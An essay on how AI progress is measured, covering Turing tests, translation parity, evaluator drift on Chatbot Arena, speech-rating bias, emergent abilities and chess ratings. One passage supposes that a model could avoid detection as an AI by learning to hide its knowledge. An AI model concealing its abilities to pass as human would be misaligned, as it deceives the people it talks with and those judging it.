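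In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often use chatbots for writing to label 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about one article. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, found no consistent link between how often people used chatbots and how well they did in the Turing test. The two findings are compatible because an article gives readers hundreds of words in a model's usual style, whereas Jones and Bergen gave the model a persona that told it to abandon that style, in messages of at most 300 characters. A majority vote of five is also more reliable than one interrogator's judgment.

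Detection software has a similar weakness. Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, which caught nearly every passage a model wrote from a simple prompt but missed about one in five passages written to imitate a particular author.

Whether people can tell AI work from human work depends partly on the standard used. *A moral Turing test*, a study on Google DeepMind's research site, describes experiments in which people read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written them. Their accuracy was consistently better than chance but below 75 percent, the usual threshold for a noticeable difference. The difference was therefore too small to notice by that definition, but the models still failed by the standard many Turing tests use, because people did better than chance.

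### How machine translation lost its parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters scored translations one sentence at a time, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk gave the same translations to professional translators, who compared the human and machine versions. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw isolated sentences. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't catch errors that only show up in context, such as a company name that differs from the one used two sentences earlier.

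Antonio Toral and colleagues found two more reasons to doubt the claim of parity between human and machine translation. Some of the test's Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and when the researchers used only text originally written in Chinese, the evidence no longer supported parity. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine translations better than non-experts did.

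Microsoft's system was a real advance, but Microsoft announced that it had crossed the threshold based on one kind of rater reading one sentence at a time. In the re-tests, the same system did not cross the threshold when expert raters read longer texts.

### From imitation to competence

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't win a model half its games in a Turing test, because the model must seem more human than the real person it is up against. The result shows that a model can take a stranger's place in a short text chat, which matters to anyone concerned about fraud, but it is much weaker evidence of general competence.

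ELIZA is the clearest evidence that passing for human is a poor measure of an AI's capability. In Turing test games, interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o 21 percent of the time, although GPT-4o can write software and translate between languages, and ELIZA can do little except turn a user's words into questions. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

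A model's abilities can also reveal that it is an AI. Interrogators were especially accurate when they picked as human the witness who lacked knowledge that, as one of them put it, "any AI should know". In Zhang and colleagues' live test, fluency in chemistry or physics jargon helped expose the model, and Dawel's participants learned to distrust faces that were too well proportioned. A model that learns more chemistry may therefore become easier to detect unless it also learns when not to show that knowledge.

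Across the study, a system's ability to pass as human had little to do with its scores on standard measures of quality. In the captioning task, for example, a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP on the usual automatic tests, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to identify as AI. Many of the systems were old by 2026, so the relationship might differ for current models.

A chance score may also reflect the judges' limits more than the AI's ability. In the eye-movement task, people judged whether a person or a program had produced a pattern of glances over a picture. As a check, Zhang and colleagues sometimes laid the glances over the wrong picture, and judges did no better than chance on those trials. They spotted a crude fake, a single repeated point, 82 percent of the time. If judges can't tell when the glances belong to another picture, their failure to spot a program's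 glances is weak evidence that the program looks at pictures as people do.

Once a model passes as human, later test results are hard to interpret as progress or decline. GPT-5 was newer and more capable than GPT-4.5, yet online workers picked it as the human in 59 percent of games, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4.5. The drop could be due to the longer games or to a change in how people expect an AI to sound.

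## Do judges become stricter while the models stay the same?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena became stricter between May 2023 and August 2024, rejecting the answers of unchanged models more and more often. This is evaluator drift, a change over time in how judges rate the same outputs.

In the example of six models, the user's standard stayed fixed. A fixed standard can make steady progress look like a jump, but an unchanged model will keep getting the same verdicts. A rising standard has different effects, which the table below shows for the same six models. Quality improves by one σ (the noise in the user's judgments) with each release, while the rising standard goes up by half a σ. The rising standard equals the fixed one midway between the third and fourth releases.

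| Latest release | Latest model accepted, fixed standard (%) | Latest model accepted, rising standard (%) | Model 4 accepted, rising standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10.6 | – |
| 2 | 6.7 | 22.7 | – |
| 3 | 30.9 | 40.1 | – |
| 4 | 69.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 77.3 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 89.4 | 22.7 |

With the rising standard, the largest gain is 20 points instead of 38, and the fourth model barely stands out. But a user who accepted 60 percent of that model's answers when it was new accepts only 23 percent two releases later, and might sincerely complain that the model "got dumber".

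### Why a standard might move

According to psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each stimulus against a reference level that combines their past experiences. As the models a person uses get better, the reference level rises, and an old model's answer seems worse.

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, from the mid-1960s, deals with ratings such as "good" or "poor". It treats a rating as a compromise between two positions:

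rating = w × (position in the range) + (1 − w) × (position in the ranking)

The first position is how far the item lies along the range from the worst to the best item the judge has encountered. The second is the share of the other items it ranks above, and w is the weight on the first position.

Suppose a user has tried five models with qualities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The best one gets the top rating of 1. Then three new models appear, with qualities of 56, 58 and 60. The position of the model at 50 within the range falls to (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.80, and it is now better than only four of the other seven models, or 0.57. Weighting these two numbers equally gives it a rating of 0.69. If only the model at 60 had been added, its rating would have fallen only to 0.80, so several slightly better models lower the rating more than one does.

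### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

To test whether standards rise, researchers need people to judge the same models repeatedly without knowing which models they are judging. Chatbot Arena happened to collect such judgments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Some of these models were dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, which the vendor publishes as unchanging, and others were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The study excluded names such as chatgpt-4o-latest, which can point to a different model from one month to the next.

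Chen and colleagues assume that a voter chooses "both are bad", instead of a winner or a tie, when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

Here q_a and q_b are the qualities of the two answers as the voter perceives them, and r is the voter's standard. The rule behind the acceptance curve is applied to the better answer, which has to fall short of r.

The researchers gave each of the 2,231 pairs its own baseline and estimated how verdicts on the same pair changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 percent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. They had to combine many overlapping pairs to estimate this trend, because few pairs stayed on the site for long. Weighted by votes, the median pair was compared over only about two months, and 92 percent of the votes came from 2024.

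Fourteen pairs did meet often in both years, with at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. In all fourteen, voters chose "both are bad" more often in the later period, and the overall share went from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. On the normal curve, that is a shift of

z(0.233) − z(0.155) = −0.73 + 1.02 = 0.29

standard deviations in the 5.3 months that separated the early votes from the late ones on average. The unit here is the spread across voters and questions together, which is wider than one person's judging noise.

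The ranking of the models hardly moved in 2024. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model 66.5 percent of the time, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The 95 percent confidence interval allows a change of at most 1.9 points in either direction from January to mid-August. Over the same period, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points during 2023, but there were few votes then and most of them concerned a small set of early models.

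Meanwhile, the average rating of models on the site rose by 245 Elo points, and a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4 percent of all votes in the first month and 20.6 percent in the last, including votes on models that could change.

Voters' rising standards may have hidden a lot of progress in AI. By August 2024, voters rejected the same pair 17.8 percentage points more often than in May 2023. If that drift applied equally to every pair on the site, a rough calculation suggests that voters with May 2023 standards would have rejected about 3 percent of the August 2024 pairs instead of 20.6 percent. Given the uncertainty in the drift, the figure could be as high as about 8 percent. Someone who tracked only the share of rejected answers would have seen no progress over those fifteen months.

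### Did something other than the judges change?

The same pair of models could also get more rejections if people asked harder questions, companies ran the models differently, the website changed or different people used it. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by restricting or adjusting the data.

| Possible cause | Votes or comparison | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
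| – | All unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Questions | Adjusted for language, topic, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Questions | Easy English questions with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Serving | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Serving | Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Serving | Models with stable answer length | 1.16 |
| Website | Within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
| Voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
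| Voters | Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 |

The rise remains in every test, though some of the lower figures suggest other causes contributed. The tests on questions are the weakest because the public record leaves out the text and only labels each question by features such as language, complexity and whether it involves code. Two questions with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty, and people who know what AI can do may ask for more in ways the labels don't capture.

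"Serving" means how a company runs a model, including hidden instructions and limits on length. If these change, a fixed model can behave differently. Answer length is a partial check for such changes, and it stayed stable for only 8 of the 40 models examined. For example, answers from gpt-4-0125-preview got about 4 percent shorter each month, after allowing for the opponent and the length of the question. The trend was smaller among the eight stable models, but still clearly positive.

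The website's public code history records 56 changes to the voting page. When the researchers compared votes only within the periods between changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month. Many of those periods lasted just a few days, which makes a slow trend hard to estimate.

The best evidence that the judges changed comes from comparing each voter's verdicts over time. The 24,508 voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month became harsher. If the crowd had become more sceptical only because enthusiasts left, each person's verdicts would have stayed level. The strictest comparison, between the same voter's verdicts on the same pair at least a month apart, uses only 11,642 votes. Each "voter" is a network address, so a household or a university can count as one person.

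Newcomers arrived with higher standards too. For each month later that people joined, they rejected the same pair 1.25 points more often on their first recorded vote. They can't have picked up that standard by voting on Arena, unless they had used the site before from another address. They may have learned it from other chatbots, or later arrivals may have been different kinds of people.

### A higher standard or closer scrutiny?

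A vote of "both are bad" doesn't show whether the voter has raised their standard or is checking answers more closely. Demanding more of an answer raises r, while learning to check citations and run the code lowers q_a and q_b, because the voter notices faults they used to miss. Either change makes the same answers fail more often.

The stronger model's share of decisive votes didn't grow in 2024, as it should have if closer scrutiny had also made voters better at telling answers apart. Voters may still have been checking more carefully, because they may have found new faults in both answers without changing their preference. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers. Including answers with known flaws would show whether people had begun to notice more of them.

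The reason for the change is also uncertain. The most obvious explanation is that the models improved, and adaptation-level theory predicts this effect. But the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well. Arena's software chooses which models voters see, and the researchers found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong one. This is consistent with Helson's theory, because a reference point that pools months of experience would barely move after one more encounter. It is also consistent with exposure to better models having nothing to do with the drift.

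People may also widen their idea of a bad answer as bad answers become rare. Levari and colleagues found that people became more willing to report something as it became rarer, but according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who search for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it. Feedback on whether their judgments were right can affect the direction of the shift, and Arena voters never get this feedback.

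The drift was also uneven. "Both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs jumped by about 5 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, or nearly three months of the usual drift, and by almost 9 points in the last week of the data, when traffic also surged. But they fell slightly when GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version took the lead. The researchers could examine only five arrivals of a new top-rated model, and the results were mixed, so it is unclear whether a much better model can raise standards within days. If it can, older models will suddenly seem to get worse.

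The data end in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and don't show whether standards have kept rising since. The rise can't continue indefinitely at 1.71 points a month, because after about four years voters would reject every answer from an average pair.

### Old voices beside new ones

Researchers in speech synthesis (software that reads text aloud) noticed a similar problem earlier. They usually measure naturalness by the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate the best systems of each older type from a 2013 contest, the Blizzard Challenge, alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

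Those listeners might have been stricter because nine years had passed or because they heard better voices in the same session. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, isolated the second effect. They started from an earlier test, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), in which 304 listeners rated samples from 187 sources, mostly synthesis systems and some human speakers. They repeatedly kept the better half of the sources until 11 remained. A new group of listeners rated each set without hearing the voices that had been dropped.

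In the original test, nobody gave any of the top 11 the lowest rating. Listeners who heard only those 11 used it often, even though five of the 11 were recordings of people. The lowest-ranked system's score fell by 1.28 points. Chance may explain some of that drop, since the researchers chose the 11 by their original scores, and a system that had scored too high by chance would score lower in any retest. Listeners still used the high ratings more often than the low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

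The narrow test also found statistically significant differences in 25 of the 55 possible pairs of the top 11 systems, compared with 2 in the original test, although it had only about a quarter more ratings per system. As a field improves and researchers stop including its old failures in their tests, listeners stretch the same scale over a smaller range of quality. The moving standard therefore doesn't always hide progress, and in tests of this kind it can make a small gap between two good systems look large.

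Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, a Google speech system whose reported score fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. They warn that such scores aren't comparable, because the listeners, sentences and even the training data differed. A reader who saw only the three scores might well think the system had got worse.

### Correcting for drift with frozen references

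A frozen reference is a model or output that evaluators keep unchanged and have people judge again in each period. Any change in its ratings must then come from something other than the reference. In 2009, the Blizzard Challenge organizers put three systems from earlier years back into the test as frozen references. They advised comparing new systems across years by their rank relative to these benchmarks rather than by their raw scores.

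Chen and colleagues tried the method on eighteen models that had each received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Based only on their own votes, seventeen of the eighteen seemed to be getting significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then measured the monthly drift on pairs that did not include it and subtracted that from the model's own results. For example, if rejections of a model rose by 10 points in half a year and rejections of the reference pairs rose by 8, only 2 points would be attributed to the model itself. After this correction, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month.

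This re-anchoring removed about six-sevenths of the trend, so the models shared most of it, but the judges didn't necessarily cause it. If people had begun to ask harder questions, rejections would have risen for all the models, and re-anchoring would have removed that rise too. A fixed set of questions and answers would be a more rigorous reference.

Ratings can still depend on context when listeners have reference recordings. Le Maguer, King and Harte later ran four more experiments, and according to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, they recommend replacing the mean opinion score with methods such as MUSHRA for the time being. In a MUSHRA test, listeners compare several systems with a hidden recording of the best possible quality and one or more fixed anchor samples. But Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment in which scores on such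 a test shifted with the mix of good and bad samples, even though the anchors stayed the same.

Ratings may also drift upward. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system, and one human-written idea appeared in both rounds without the raters' knowledge. The repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10 in the second round. The rise was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the raters had become stricter.

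Between the rounds, the team tuned the AI system to the first set of ratings. The ideas it selected for the second round seemed better than its first selection, but the gain disappeared when the team subtracted each person's change in rating for the human-written idea. Without this correction, drift would have exaggerated progress instead of hiding it. The correction was noisy because it relied on that one idea, and a person's two ratings of it had to differ by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. The correction could therefore have hidden a small real gain.

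### When the service did get worse

Rising standards make it tempting to dismiss every complaint that a model "got dumber". In early 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained that it had declined, and they were right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so that the tool would respond faster. It reversed this on April 7.
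- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. The tool became forgetful and repetitive until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

All of these changed the software between the model and the user. The models themselves stayed the same, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a frozen reference tested there would have shown no decline while users of Claude Code were getting worse results.

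Anthropic had trouble confirming the complaints. The three changes affected different users at different times, and at first the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' daily use initially reproduced the problems. Specific, reproducible examples eventually helped to identify them. A user who says only that the tool feels worse gives the company nothing to check, and a user whose expectations had risen might say the same thing.

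Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (September 2025) records an earlier case in which the company investigated complaints and found faults. Chen and colleagues also cite Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who found that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than in March.

The timing of complaints can help identify their cause. At the average pace on Arena, somebody who judged 100 pairs of answers a month would reject fewer than two more each month, which few people would notice from week to week. A wave of complaints that begins within days of a software update is better explained by a fault than by stricter judges, although the jump in rejections after GPT-4o's release is a reason not to rely on timing alone.

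## What else can make steady progress look sudden?

Steady progress can look sudden even when no human judges the results. A test may count only perfect answers, or a model may learn a skill abruptly in training. A machine may overtake an opponent whose strength stays the same, or a tool may become just reliable enough to save time. None of these requires a perceptual threshold, and a test can distinguish each from one.

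### All-or-nothing scoring

A language model writes its answer one token (roughly a word) at a time. Suppose each token is right with probability p, whatever happened to the others, and a test counts an answer only if all n tokens are right. Then

success rate = pⁿ

For an answer of 50 tokens, this gives:

| Right tokens (%) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Perfect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
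| 90 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 93 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 96 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 60.5 |

When accuracy per token rises in three equal steps, the share of perfect answers rises by about 2, then 10, then 48 percentage points. A computer can do all the scoring, so this pattern doesn't depend on human perception.

How sudden this looks depends on which improvements count as equal. Going from 96 to 99 percent accuracy cuts the error rate by three quarters, while the same three-point gain from 90 percent cuts it by less than a third. If each release instead halved the error rate, from 10 percent to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6, the share of perfect answers would rise from 0.5 percent to 8, 28, 53 and 73, and no release would gain more than about 25 points.

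The scoring rule became central to a debate about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these abilities seem sudden only because of how researchers score them.

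Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct next token. In symbols, the loss is −log p, so p = e^(−loss). Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If it follows a power law in the number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts), with constants N₀ and a, then

loss = (N₀/N)^a

success rate ≈ exp(−n × (N₀/N)^a)

The average number of wrong tokens is roughly n(1 − p), which falls smoothly as the model grows.

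Researchers usually plot results against the logarithm of model size. On such a plot, a longer answer (a larger n in this formula) moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape, so success rises later but no more steeply. Long answers can still look more abrupt, as Schaeffer and colleagues also note, because researchers have few very large models to test and short tests miss rare successes. A model that gets 0.5 percent of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test 60 percent of the time.

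Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The skill seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when the researchers counted only exact answers of four or five digits, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted how many corrections the same answers needed. In a longer test, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

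They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tests. Over 92 percent of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified in it appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. If most did, most jumps would appear under them anyway. Rescoring the same outputs is better evidence, and it made the jumps disappear for Google's LaMDA models.

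Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. As they made small image-reconstruction networks larger, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. The cutoff works much like a user's standard for an acceptable answer. They knew of no study that had measured whether human judgment has thresholds of this kind, and they didn't claim that every jump was an artifact.

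More recent models show the same effect. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, gave a range of weak to middling current models math problems whose answers had several parts. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single model succeeded, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly.

An evaluator can test whether a scoring rule caused a jump by rescoring the same saved answers with partial credit. If a computer does the scoring both times and only the exact-match score jumps, the rule caused the jump, because the answers are the same and no person judged them.

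### Abrupt learning

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores, which give partial credit, smooth out some jumps but not others. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models with up to 32 billion parameters and tracked their results on twelve tests as their loss fell. Results on eight tests improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, then improved gradually.

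On the two exam tests, the turning point remained when the researchers switched to continuous scores. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. It improved before the turning point, but only to 0.75. Giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent, which requires no knowledge, also scores 0.75, while always giving option A a probability of 100 percent averages 1.5. A continuous score can therefore improve smoothly while a model only becomes less confident, so partial credit also calls for caution.

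Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a leap, so somebody who tried every model in turn would have seen a slow climb. The bend does make forecasting hard, because results from models that are still guessing don't show what comes next. The value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same data and with the same way of splitting text into tokens, and the researchers warn that larger models may have no further turning points.

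Chance can also make gradual progress look like a leap. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained each size of model 200 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, failures and successes. Success first became possible quite abruptly, for example when models reached three layers. From then on, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size.

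Suppose a company trains one model at each of four increasing sizes. A successful training run produces a model that scores 90 percent, a failed run produces one that scores 5 percent, and the chance of success rises with size from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average scores over many runs would be 22, 39, 56 and 73 percent, but the company might see 5, 5, 90 and 90, a leap of 85 points between the second and third models. The third model really is far better than the second, but the leap came at that size partly by luck.

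The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain them. No one knows whether the largest models behave this way, because training one even a few times costs too much. As a substitute, the researchers reset the final layers of two of Alibaba's small Qwen models and trained them further, 80 times for each mixture of data. With one mixture, the smaller model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, formed one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above. Guessing among four options earns 25 percent, so the clusters differed largely in whether the model had learned to answer in the right format. Learning the format may also explain part of the bend that Du and colleagues found on the same test.

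In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced such jumps to changes inside the model. They studied Pythia, a family of small models with published checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training). In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied between training runs with different random seeds, and larger models made the jump earlier on average.

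The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied the 16 most influential patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model changed and the jump wasn't only in the measurement. But the evidence comes from narrow tasks and models with at most 410 million parameters. Most checkpoints were also 1,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been gradual within that interval.

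Probability can also exaggerate a jump, because the preferences a model calculates pass through an S-shaped function before they become probabilities. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure without this problem:

m = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

For most of the grammatical rules tested, m rose during the same part of training as accuracy, so the accuracy score didn't create the improvement. The rise in m wasn't necessarily abrupt, though. Different rules improved at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly.

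A model can learn individual skills abruptly and still improve smoothly overall if it learns them at different times. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a small model on an artificial task with 16 separate rules, and its loss fell in a series of jumps as it learned them. With thousands of skills instead of 16, the individual jumps would be too small to see in the average. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports that small models learned some skills, such as copying, in sharp transitions and others gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that safety tests on one checkpoint offer limited assurance about later ones.

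Some reported transitions may combine abrupt learning with all-or-nothing scoring. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one letter at a time. Statistics on the words it produced changed sharply when it began writing real words instead of fragments, but the loss showed no such transition. But some of those statistics depend on whether a word is correct, and a word is correct only if every letter is. If the model's accuracy per letter rose from 80 to 95 percent, correct five-letter words would rise from 33 to 77 percent by the formula pⁿ. The study covers only one small model, so it can't show how common such transitions are.

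Researchers with access to a model's training can check for abrupt learning by scoring closely spaced checkpoints on a continuous scale, then repeating the training with different random seeds. If the score still jumps between neighbouring checkpoints, the model itself changed abruptly. If the jump comes at a different point with each seed, no particular model size or amount of training was decisive. Ordinary users see only finished releases, so they can't tell whether a skill developed in an hour of training or over months.

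### A fixed opponent

A machine's progress can also look sudden because people compare it with something that isn't improving. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, points out in his essay "Horses" (December 2025) that chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades. By his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90 percent ten years later.

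The Elo formula gives a slower handover. A score of 10 percent corresponds to a rating 382 points below the opponent's, and 90 percent to a rating 382 points above. A program must gain 763 points to go from one to the other, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. To do it in ten years, programs would have had to gain 76 points a year.

The historical record suggests a similar pace. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program rose from a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, when it passed the highest human rating. That is an average gain of 43 points a year over 49 years. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The 1957 rating is uncertain because it comes from a graph that cites no source. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

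If programs had improved in a straight line from 1957 to 2006 and continued at the same pace, they would have overtaken players of different strengths at these dates:

| Opponent | Rating | Program scores 10% | Program draws level | Program scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average player | 1500 | 1964 | 1973 | 1982 |
| Professional | 2200 | 1981 | 1990 | 1999 |
| Garry Kasparov in 2006 | 2851 | 1996 | 2005 | 2014 |

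Each handover takes almost 18 years, and the average player loses the lead more than 30 years before Kasparov does. The change looks sudden mainly to people who watch only one opponent and remember only who won. A computer can also win a single match well before the handover is complete. AI Impacts notes that Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov doesn't imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

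Programs for other games also took decades to cross the range of human skill. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, finds that backgammon programs needed about 20 years. Machines crossed the range within years mainly in narrow or easy tasks, such as arithmetic. If general AI combined many skills that each took decades to cross the range, its overall performance probably wouldn't cross it much faster.

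Grace also gives reasons why general AI might be different. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles, whereas a very rough calculation suggests human brains gain about 300 points for each doubling in size. A machine would need 13 to 25 doublings to go from a score of 10 percent to 90 percent at the chess programs' rate, but only two or three at the brain's rate. Grace calls both the scaling of human intelligence and the importance of hardware open questions. The game programs are therefore weak evidence about how quickly a general-purpose model would overtake people.

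Replacing the fixed opponent with the previous year's program tests for this cause. If programs gain 50 rating points a year, each new one scores 57 percent against its predecessor, and the leap disappears. Choosing a stronger or weaker human as the fixed opponent also changes the date of the leap.

### When a tool becomes worth using

A small improvement in a technology can greatly increase its value. In One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, the business professor Ethan Mollick gives the example of digital cameras, which had only a niche market until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, then took over within a couple of years. He describes a similar experience with AI in 2024, when he wanted to graph data from an old PDF. A model had failed at such tasks earlier that year, but two newer ones completed this one almost perfectly. He decided to use AI for such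 work from then on, though he still intended to check the results.

The cost of checking largely determines when a tool becomes worth using. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and an AI's answer takes 20 minutes to check. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the user does the job by hand after all. With a probability p that the answer is right, the average time is

20 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

This falls below 60 minutes once p exceeds one third. In general, the tool saves time once p exceeds the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. The calculation assumes that asking takes no time and that a check catches every error.

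A user could also skip the check and accept the occasional undetected error. Suppose each such error costs ten hours to put right:

| Right answers (%) | Ask and check (min) | Ask without checking (min) | Most time saved compared with working by hand (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62 | 420 | 0 |
| 60 | 44 | 240 | 16 |
| 90 | 26 | 60 | 34 |
| 96 | 22 | 24 | 38 |
| 99 | 21 | 6 | 54 |

Raising accuracy from 60 to 90 percent saves the user an extra 18 minutes. Raising it from 96 to 99 percent saves an extra 16, because the user can stop checking. The time saved rises continuously, but the user's behaviour changes abruptly at 33 percent, when the user starts to delegate these jobs, and at just over 96 percent, when the user stops checking them.

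Users seldom know how reliable a tool is, so they may change their behaviour at the wrong time. A tool that is right 96 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of completing 20 jobs without an error. Many people would stop checking after such a run, and Mollick expects to become less careful himself eventually.

A tool can also become worth using without getting more capable. Mollick compared two features that let a chatbot write and run code, and found the one with fewer functions more useful because it was faster and easier to use.

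High reliability matters even more when a job has many steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 groups, each with four variations on one task. The researchers measured accuracy on a single try and estimated how often a model would get all four variations right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below shows how often that would happen if every answer had the same, independent chance of being right.

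| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) | All 16 right if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort tested | 97.8 | 92.4 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9 | 74.3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest effort tested | 91.2 | 63.0 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, highest effort tested | 74.8 | 25.6 | 1 |

When GPT-6.2 Astra spent more effort on reasoning, its accuracy on a single try rose by only 3 points, but its consistency rose by 18. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency, although refusals to answer accounted for about 4 points of the consistency gap.

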